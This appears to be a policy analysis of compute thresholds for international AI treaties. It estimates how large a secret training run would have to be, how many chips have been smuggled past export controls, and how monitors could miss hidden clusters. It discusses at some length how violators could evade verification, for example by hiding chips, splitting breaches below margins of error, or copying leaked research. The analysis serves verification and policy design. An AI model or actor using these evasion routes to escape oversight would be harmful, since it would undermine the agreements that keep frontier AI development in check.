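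In Aguirre's example of how a ban could work, the US government tells companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, which is more than 300 times the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, the training of both counts towards the limit. Aguirre also sets a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on running a model after training. A developer could therefore breach his rules with a model whose own training took far less than 10^27 FLOP.

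The 10^27 FLOP limit in *A Narrow Path* is also stricter than it looks. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the plan also bans processing speeds above 10^19 FLOP per second, the capacity of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If this ban applies to training clusters, the largest legal cluster would need almost eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. In a month it could perform about 10^25 FLOP, which is ten times MIRI's limit, whereas 10^27 is a thousand times that limit.

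The remaining figure, 10^25 FLOP, may not mark a ban. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it as an initial ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, and crossing it would bring closer scrutiny. They do not derive the number from a particular danger. They suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the limit, using tests of what models can do and leaving a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

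### Legal limits and significance thresholds

The four figures are legal limits at which developers must stop or ask permission, not significance thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes such limits as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. Such a filter can be useful even if it catches many harmless models.

MIRI's limit is meant to be low enough that a training run just above it would do no harm. MIRI cannot say how much larger a harmful run would be, and whether any monitoring system is adequate depends on that number. Suppose monitors can reliably find secret runs of 10^25 FLOP or more. If runs become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, the monitors will miss some illegal runs but catch every dangerous one. If the danger begins at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, they will miss runs that could defeat the agreement.

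A high legal limit may allow countries to build dangerous models. For example, if models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP and the ban starts at 10^27, a country could legally build a dangerous model. Even perfect verification would only show that the country had complied, so lowering the detection floor would not help.

Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on how large a breach counts as significant, as well as on the size at which they must declare a run. The breach threshold would give monitors a target, but a potential cheater would also learn from it how much the others were prepared to overlook.

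### What verification studies say about size

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to naming a size. It covers activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, but suggests that governments might find it practical to check only those that use hundreds of thousands. It gives practical reasons for ignoring smaller activities. To catch these, monitors would have to intrude on smaller computing clusters and even on consumer hardware. Verification also tends to rely on random samples and approximate measurements, so monitors might mistake a small violation for statistical noise.

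These reasons concern the detection floor and the cost of lowering it, and they do not show that smaller activities are harmless. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale. Whether their scope is adequate depends on the limit an agreement sets. Five thousand H100-equivalents running for three months at 40 per cent utilisation perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is roughly a sixtieth of a 10^27 limit, so monitors who could find activities of this size could detect runs well below that limit. It is also 16 times MIRI's limit, so the same monitors could miss many runs that MIRI would ban.

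Baker and colleagues also note that small violations can add up. A country might hide 3,000 chips in an undeclared building and misreport the work of another 3,000 in a declared data centre. If the monitors' margin of error is 4,000 chips in each case, both violations could go unnoticed, although together they involve 6,000. A significance threshold therefore has to apply to the total, but monitors usually check each type of violation separately.

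The study leaves open which rules would achieve a government's aims. Inspectors might establish that a developer used fewer than a certain number of operations, but someone else would have to show that staying below that number kept the world safe. Koopmanschap and Barten found that three other verification studies (Wasil and colleagues, 2024; Harack and colleagues, 2025; Scher and Thiergart, 2025) also leave the compute threshold open. All four concentrate on methods rather than complete agreements. That is reasonable for methods that might serve many treaties, but nobody can call them adequate until a particular treaty sets a threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten do not choose one either, but they examine how well each method works as the facility it must find gets smaller, so that governments can compare the results with whatever limit they adopt.

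Aaron Scher's study with Thiergart lists up to a hundred policies for verifying and enforcing agreements but doesn't set a compute threshold. Later in 2025, he and his MIRI colleagues drafted an agreement with a specific purpose, preventing superintelligence, and proposed a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. They describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

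## How large a secret training run would have to be

The published limits on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A secret project that trained for 100 days would need about 290 H100-equivalents to reach the lowest limit and about 290,000 to reach the highest. As before, total compute is calculated by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, utilisation and running time.

At 10^15 FLOP per second and 40 per cent utilisation, one H100-equivalent performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in a hundred days (8.64 million seconds). In the same time, a cluster of 10,000 performs 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, one of 100,000 performs 3.5 × 10^26, and one of 500,000 performs 1.7 × 10^27. Sixteen chips, enough to fill two ordinary servers, would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

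Real projects may do better or worse. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their figures are for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. For reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards its successes, they assume 5 to 20 per cent in one version of their calculation and 1 to 10 per cent in another. Most of this stage is spent generating the attempts, which uses the chips inefficiently. At 10 per cent utilisation, the cluster of 10,000 would perform less than 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, a quarter of the figure above.

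Lower-precision arithmetic has the opposite effect. The H100-equivalent assumes 16-bit numbers, and in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) count twice as many operations per second for 8-bit numbers. At that rate, the same 10,000 chips would reach 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP. An agreement that sets a limit in FLOP therefore has to specify the numerical precision.

A cheat can also run its chips for longer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that runs of more than about nine months are inefficient, because a developer could start later with better chips and algorithms and still finish with a better model. This inefficiency matters less to a cheat that cannot buy more chips and whose rivals have stopped. In two years, 10,000 chips could perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP if they went undetected. The chips also don't have to be in one building.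 Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips, though slow connections between them would probably reduce utilisation.

### The largest known runs

Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Berg and Ho put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at about 4 × 10^26. Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI counted above 10^26 FLOP, and the institute expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

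The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its data is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 calculations. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) cites a newer figure from the New York Times, which reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly an octillion (10^27), about twice as many. The table compares the three example clusters with these runs.

| Run | Total FLOP | H100-equivalents needed to finish in 100 days |
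|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10^24 | 900 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6,000 |
| **Secret cluster of 10,000** | 3.5 × 10^25 | 10,000 |
| **Secret cluster of 100,000** | 3.5 × 10^26 | 100,000 |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4 × 10^26 | 116,000 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Nearly 10^27 | Nearly 290,000 |
| **Secret cluster of 500,000** | 1.7 × 10^27 | 500,000 |

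The smallest of the three clusters would exceed GPT-4's training compute but perform only 7 per cent as many operations as Grok 4 took. That is no longer much by industry standards. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), one site could complete more than 20 such runs in a month. The cluster of 100,000 chips would nearly match Grok 3 and perform a third as many operations as GPT-6 Astra took. Only the cluster of 500,000 would exceed every known run, and it would have more than twice as many chips as xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 and which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identifies as the leading system of March 2025.

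A smaller run can still produce a leading model. In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that these included models that had advanced the frontier. At 40 per cent utilisation, 29,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

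In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure included reinforcement learning and called it really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions and guessed that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, might have needed 3 × 10^26. He added that everything depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require.

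Public estimates of training compute cannot settle how large a secret run would have to be. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Using such an estimate to work out how much compute a given ability requires would be circular. Epoch AI calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, speculative. McCandlish said that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, so outside estimates for other secretive developers may also be too high.

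### The computing around the final run

All these figures cover only the run that produced the finished model. Before it, developers test ideas on small models, generate training data, restart failed runs, and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with 9.6 per cent going to the final runs of released models. From stock market listing documents, they estimate that the share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The estimates have wide margins of error, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent if its video models are left out of the final runs.

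These are shares of spending, so they correspond more closely to chip time than to FLOP. The two differ because experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. If that is a tenth of the project's chip time, the whole project needs about 79,000 H100-equivalents for a year. At MiniMax's share, it needs about 35,000.

A secret project might manage with less, since it wants one model rather than a range of products and can copy methods that others have already tested. Denain and Wu note that a company behind the frontier can learn from publications and rumours, train on the output of better models, or concentrate on what it knows to be possible. MiniMax's higher share fits this, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai's share does not fit, so the evidence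 is weak. In any case, the saving would shrink as the project caught up, because a project trying to overtake everyone would run out of others to copy and have to run its own experiments, including the ones that fail.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how research computing affects progress, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

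rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, a secret project with as much research labour as a leading company but a tenth of its research compute would improve its methods about 35 per cent as fast, or about 13 per cent as fast with a hundredth of the compute. The exponents are assumptions, but Tadepalli argues that his conclusion does not depend on them. He thinks the pattern favours restricting research compute, which a limit on final runs would not do.

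Companies also need chips to run their finished models for customers. OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between serving customers and R&D, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and less than a third of it went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A secret project has no customers, so it could use those chips for research.

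These shares allow a rough check on the size of the largest runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 1.3 to 2.2 million. If half were used for research and a tenth of that half for final training runs, about 87,000 were available for those runs. In a year they could perform 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, close to the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra. The match may be a coincidence, because the one-tenth share dates from 2024 and a year's computing can go into several models.

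### Better results without a larger run

Developers can improve a model a good deal after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when discussing pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested using this loss to set common limits on AI companies. In data from Kaplan reproduced by the Japanese site oaoage in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than any of them but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

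OpenAI followed GPT-4.5 with GPT-5, which used less training compute. Epoch AI attributes this to the company's decision to do as much later-stage training as it could on a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies getting comparable gains with far less compute by improving models they had already pretrained. Reinforcement learning still uses chips, so monitors should count that compute in the run's total. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pretraining but accept that agreements may have to cover the later stages too.

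Inference, the running of a finished model, can raise performance without further training. The user can let the model reason for longer before it answers, or have it attempt the same problem many times and keep the best result. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises with their number, just as repeated New START inspections raised the chance of catching an overloaded missile. A model that finds a working attack on a computer program in 2 per cent of attempts will find at least one in 87 per cent of batches of 100. Repetition does not help if the model can never solve the problem. The user also needs an easy way to recognise success, such as running the attack on a test machine. A government that asks for 100 war plans has no such test, so it gains much less.

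The computing involved is small compared with a training run. A model performs roughly two operations per active weight for each token (word fragment) it writes. With 100 billion active weights and 10,000 tokens per attempt, a batch of 100 attempts takes 2 × 10^17 FLOP, or about half an hour on one H100 at 10 per cent utilisation. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could process more than 400,000 such batches a day. The cluster's operator might also use the model for AI research. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites self-reported estimates that AI makes researchers about two to four times as productive, though the reports behind both figures include strong cautions about relying on them.

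How far inference can make up for a smaller training run is uncertain. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up around the time developers introduced models that reason at length. Developers were also expanding reinforcement learning at the same time, so Epoch AI could not cleanly separate the two causes. One of its four measures, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The test's limits may have held the newer models back, but Epoch AI also notes that developers had not aimed their recent training at such tasks.

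Inference also helps lawful developers. A rival with a million declared chips can make far more attempts than a secret cluster of 10,000, unless the agreement restricts what the rival may run. Extra inference is therefore more worrying under the absolute measure, where a single successful attempt may cause the harm.

### How large a significant run might be

Under the relative measure, how large a secret run must be depends on what the other parties are allowed to train. If an agreement requires only advance notice, a secret model has to compete with the best lawful ones. A project with methods as good as Anthropic's might do that with 10^26 FLOP, while one with less efficient methods might need 10^27 or more. The compute required could also rise quickly. Berg and Ho estimated in 2025 that the United States could carry out a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 if it pooled the country's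 AI chips and spent on the scale of the Apollo programme. A hidden run of 10^27 FLOP would be 200 times smaller, and so insignificant by this measure.

A cap lowers the requirement, because the secret model only has to beat what the cap allows. With the fivefold annual growth assumed earlier, and better methods left aside:

lead in years = log(secret run ÷ cap) ÷ log 5

Under a cap of 10^25, a secret run of 2.2 × 10^25 would give a six-month lead, and a run of 5 × 10^25 would give a one-year lead. Both are far smaller than the run that trained Grok 3. But the formula works only if the parties also withdraw the models they trained before the cap. If they keep using GPT-6 Astra, a secret model that is only better than a 10^25 model gives the violator nothing new, and a secret run would again have to be 10^26 or more to be militarily significant.

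For the absolute measure, the level of danger matters more than the cap. If the feared ability is one that the best models of 2026 already have, the estimate could start from McCandlish's statement of 10^26 and Nesov's guess of 3 × 10^26. A project with methods ten times better than Anthropic's would need only about 10^25. Such a gap between developers is possible. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computing. The comparison concerns models before reinforcement learning, so the saving may not carry over to dangerous abilities.

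Superintelligence has no comparable starting point. Training runs of up to about 10^27 FLOP have not produced it, which suggests that a project using the same methods would need more, though nobody can say how much more. With methods ten times more efficient, the danger might begin anywhere above 10^26 FLOP, and with methods a hundred times more efficient, anywhere above 10^25.

| Measure | What the parties fear | Significant final run, in FLOP | H100-equivalents for 100 days |
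|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | A secret lead where training is uncapped | 10^26 to 10^27 or more | 29,000 to 290,000 or more |
| Relative | A lead of 6 to 12 months over a cap of 10^25, with older models withdrawn | 2.2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 | 6,500 to 14,500 |
| Absolute | An ability that the best models of 2026 already have | 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | 2,900 to 87,000 |
| Absolute | Superintelligence | Unknown, perhaps above 10^26 with methods ten times better | Perhaps above 29,000 |

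The quality of the cheat's methods affects these figures most, since a tenfold improvement divides every chip count by ten. Under a low cap, what happens to the older models matters about as much. Utilisation has a smaller effect, with each run needing twice as many chips at 20 per cent as at 40. The last column also excludes research. A project that had to do its own experiments might need four to ten times the chip time, while one that could copy a complete and tested method might need little more than the final run.

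## How many diverted chips would matter

A secret run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 29,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. Monitors who don't know where the chips are cannot measure the run, but they may notice that chips are missing. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, a few companies make nearly all of them, and buyers and sellers keep records. An agreement could therefore set its significance threshold as a number of undeclared chips. Monitors would add up the chips factories have made, subtract those inspectors have seen and those that have broken, and treat the difference as the most anyone could be hiding.

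### Where undeclared chips come from

When an agreement starts, each party declares the chips it already has, and a party that wants to cheat can leave some out. This is probably the best opportunity for a large diversion, because the party already owns the chips and nobody has inspected them yet. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if monitors control all new chips from then on, they only have to solve the problem of hidden stock once.

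Smuggling can add to the stock later. A company in a third country buys chips for a plausible purpose and passes them on to someone barred from having them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect diversion in transit to become easier as a violator needs fewer chips, but they find no particular cluster size at which tracking stops working.

A government might also make chips without reporting them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for advanced chips infeasible at present. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Underreporting a known factory's output would be easier, especially in China, where one government has authority over both the factories and their records.

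*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, produces roughly 1/25 as much computing capacity as Nvidia. If Nvidia produced 20 million H100-equivalents in a year, Huawei would produce about 800,000. Hiding a tenth of those would yield 80,000, almost three times as many as the run of 10^26 FLOP needs.

### Counting the world's chips

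Koopmanschap and Barten take their world total of 20.2 million AI chips from Epoch AI. The unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI can name | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Chinese buyers, as a group | 1.12 million | 6% |
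| Smaller companies and unknown owners | 3.36 million | 17% |

Most of the stock is easy to attribute because few companies own it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would identify the owners of much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

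The bound applies better to a private violator than to a government. A government could order a company with a well-known stock of chips to leave some out of its declaration, so knowing who bought the chips would not be enough. Monitors also need to know where the chips are, and Epoch AI's public search for large data centres had located only about 15 per cent of the world total, or three million chips.

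The total is an estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* derives it mainly from chipmakers' revenue, supplemented by analysts and press reports, and excludes unsold inventory. A 5 per cent error would be as large as the million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unexplained. Chipmakers also record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were already operating. The other four million were on their way to data centres or awaiting installation, so an inspector who counted only working chips would have missed four times the unexplained number.

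The stock has grown considerably since then. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At those rates, there would be between 50 and 67 million H100-equivalents in the world by the end of 2026. One million missing H100-equivalents would then be 1.5 to 2 per cent of the stock, down from 5 per cent. If 5 per cent were still missing, that would be about three million.

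Most of these chips are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity added since 2022 is there and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China makes itself.

### What has escaped export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

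Epoch AI arrived at its estimate in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts this total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators find about a quarter of smuggled chips, though the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. This assumption, which draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, affects the estimate more than any other part of the calculation. The method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

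The other method estimates sales on China's black market. Reporters who looked for sellers in 2024 found dozens, so Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It multiplies the number of dealers by sales per dealer and adds some chips for buyers who bought without a dealer, which gives a median estimate of 700,000 chips for the whole period. The two results are close, but they are not fully independent, because both rely on press investigations and include some of the same chips.

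| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Aqib Zakaria | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The first row comes from a 2025 working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for CNAS, a think tank in Washington. The other estimates are similar partly because Zakaria, an analyst, projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI took the outline of its dealer calculation from the same paper.

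Court documents establish much smaller numbers. A plea deal in an American case involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s. In the largest indictment, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed on most of what it ordered, and that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI counts this case as up to 141,000 H100-equivalents, half the total in its list of allegations. Prosecutors did not bring the charges until March 2026, about ten months after those shipments, and the allegations remain unproven.

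Later reporting on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, could move the estimate in either direction. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of them, which Epoch AI lists as 111,000 H100-equivalents. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia has since visited more warehouses and says it has identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Removing the case would cut the alleged total to about 171,000. But Grunewald also cites a report in The Information that a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be more than all the chips on Epoch AI's list, although some chips may be counted in both figures.

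Trade and electricity records offer a check that does not depend on informants. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference would cover about 95,000 chips at the average price Megaspeed paid. In the Supermicro case, Grunewald notes that a Bangkok firm reportedly received servers that would need over 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centres together have a few hundred. Public purchasing records reveal far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026.

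How far this evidence applies to an AI agreement is uncertain. China never agreed to the American controls, and its law allows dealers to sell the banned chips openly. If both governments wanted an agreement to work, they could close that market and share their customs data, and smugglers would probably divert fewer chips. But a government that wanted to cheat could protect the smugglers and gather their chips in one place. The chips in Epoch AI's estimate went to many buyers, some of whom ordered 200 or 300 at a time, so China may have 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents without a secret cluster anywhere near that size.

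Chinese companies can generally rent restricted chips legally in Southeast Asia without bringing them into China. Grunewald estimates that rented and smuggled chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing. An agreement that recorded only where chips were, or who owned them, would attribute the rented ones to the wrong country.

### What a government might hide

Researchers' estimates of how many chips would escape a future agreement vary widely. A member of MIRI's governance team guesses that the monitoring in MIRI's draft would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, but stresses that nobody knows. Even the lowest figure is large compared with the draft's limits. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach the draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days. With 500,000, a training run could exceed the largest known one in 100 days.

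The AI Futures Project made a more detailed estimate for *AI 2040*, its scenario of a long, supervised slowdown. Scott Alexander explains at Astral Codex Ten that the search for existing chips would begin with the largest data centres, which are hard to hide, and then follow the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The two governments would move the chips they found to licensed sites, and each could send auditors to the other's sites. Auditors at the factories would make sure new chips also went to licensed sites.

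In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a co-author of the scenario reports a colleague's median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing capacity. The group thinks an American project could probably divert a similar share, but has studied that case less closely. In Alexander's account, 1.5 per cent of existing chips escape the search, three times the share in the Chinese estimate.

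The AI Futures Project's scenario uses a smaller example, in which about 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents, or 0.25 per cent, are hidden in 2029. The worldwide total may be too low for that date, since a stock growing 2.5-fold a year would pass 200 million in mid-2028.

How fast a secret project advances also depends on what it can learn from others. The scenario would publish all AI research, so that governments and outside experts could see what companies were doing, but a secret project could read it too. The co-author assumes that half of all progress comes from better algorithms and data and half from the computing spent on training. If 67 per cent of the first half leaks and 10 per cent of the second, through stolen models, the secret project gets:

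0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10% ≈ 38% of declared progress

Keeping the most sensitive research among a small group of auditors would reduce this to 24 per cent, and strict secrecy to 7 per cent. The co-author therefore prefers declared projects to advance by adding chips rather than by improving algorithms, because chips are easier to guard than ideas. All these figures are personal estimates.

The same author gives a secret project around a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the deal, or of getting close enough to force the others to respond. That is high for a project with half a per cent of the world's chips, but the author considers it less of a danger than the deal collapsing. Another colleague puts the chance of collapse in the first ten years at 50 per cent.

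### Why 0.25 per cent can be negligible or decisive

The same hidden stock of chips can look small or large depending on the total it is compared with. The table uses figures for the end of 2025. China's stock of about 1.8 million H100-equivalents includes the 660,000 that were smuggled. The last column uses OpenAI's research computing, which was about half of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for the company.

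| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world stock | Share of US stock | Share of China's stock | Compared with OpenAI's research computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.6% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 6% | 11% |
| 500,000 | 2.5% | 3.4% | 28% | 57% |
| 1 million | 5% | 7% | 56% | 115% |

A diversion hurts a country more when it takes a larger share of the country's chips. Diverting a million H100-equivalents in 2025 would have taken more than half of the computing China's companies relied on, and rivals would probably have noticed the shortage. The United States could have diverted the same number and kept 93 per cent of its stock. A single threshold for both countries would therefore be much easier for the United States to breach unnoticed.

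Comparing the diverted chips with a rival's research computing gives a better idea of what the violator would gain. In the 2029 example, if the leading company used 5 per cent of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents for research, slightly more than OpenAI's share in 2025, it would have 10 million. The secret project's 500,000 would be a twentieth of that. Under the formula that Tadepalli took from Greenblatt, the secret project would run at 26 per cent of the company's normal speed with equally good staff, or 5 per cent if it had a twentieth of the staff as well as a twentieth of the computing.

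The next table applies those speeds to ten years and adds the 38 per cent of declared progress that might leak. It assumes that both projects start level and that the formula, which describes only software, holds for progress in general. A "year" is the progress the leading company would make in a year without any agreement.

| What declared developers do | Their progress in ten years | Secret project with equal staff | Secret project with a twentieth of the staff |
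|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at full speed | 10 years | 3.6 years behind | 5.7 years behind |
| Slow to a quarter of that speed | 2.5 years | 1 year ahead | 1 year behind |
| Stop | None | 2.6 years ahead | Half a year ahead |

When the declared developers work at full speed, they outpace the secret project even though it copies much of their work, so diverting 0.25 per cent of the world's chips hardly matters by the relative measure. With equal staff, the secret project begins to gain on them once they slow to about two-fifths of full speed. If they stop, any progress puts it ahead. The other 99.75 per cent of chips then make no difference to the race unless their owners resume research, which they can do in time only if monitors have discovered the project.

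Staff would be less of a constraint if AI systems did much of the research, because those systems could run on the same hidden chips. A project with few people might then be closer to the middle column than to the last column. But it would have to divide its chips between running the AI researchers and testing their ideas, and the declared developers could use AI researchers too.

The absolute measure is the number of hidden chips, regardless of their share of the world's stock, so monitors have to account for a larger fraction of the stock as it grows. To be sure that no more than 500,000 H100-equivalents were missing at the end of 2025, they would have needed to account for 97.5 per cent of the stock. If the stock were 200 million, they would need to account for 99.75 per cent. Growth in the stock therefore makes a hidden cluster of a given size less important in a race, but harder to detect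 by subtracting the chips accounted for from the total.

### How long hidden chips last

Chips wear out, so a project that cannot replace them will shrink. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of Nvidia's AI chips at 3 to 6 years. This estimate may not apply to a secret project, which might keep old chips running after a commercial owner would have bought better ones. The table assumes a constant failure rate and no spares.

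| Years after the diversion | H100-equivalents left if chips last 3 years on average | If they last 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 257,000 | 358,000 |
| 5 | 94,000 | 217,000 |
| 10 | 18,000 | 94,000 |

Chip failures would help a long agreement more than a short one. After ten years, the project would have lost at least four-fifths of its chips, though even 18,000 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in under six months. Over their working lives, the original 500,000 could perform between 2 and 4 × 10^28 FLOP, at least 20 times what GPT-6 Astra took. If algorithms became 18 to 40 per cent more efficient each year, that would make up for the lost chips.

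How the hidden share changes over time depends on whether factories keep producing chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that while sales grow as fast as they have recently, the last two years of shipments make up most of the world's capacity, even if no chip ever fails. At that rate, a hidden share of 0.25 per cent would fall to 0.04 per cent within two years, before counting any failures. If an agreement halted production, declared and hidden chips would both wear out, so the hidden share would stay at about 0.25 per cent. It would rise if the violator had put spare chips aside or used its chips more gently than everyone else.

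## Violations that need little computing power

Counting chips would not reveal some serious violations. Researchers can find a better training method with a few machines, spies can copy a finished model, and a company can use its declared chips for forbidden work. The amount hidden at the start may be a poor guide to the eventual harm, as with a culture of germs that can be grown into a biological weapon. An agreement that bans such acts still needs a significance threshold. Without one, its members would have to treat every breach as grave.

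### Secret research on better methods

A better training method lets a violator get more out of its hidden chips. Suppose that with widely known methods a secret run becomes significant at 10^26 FLOP. A violator with 10,000 H100-equivalents can perform 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, so a method that needs about a third of the computing would close the gap. In general:

improvement needed = significant run ÷ largest run the violator can carry out

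With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the violator would need a 29-fold improvement, and with 16 it would need an improvement of about 1,800-fold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. A 29-fold improvement would take almost two advances of that size, and an 1,800-fold improvement would take nearly four.

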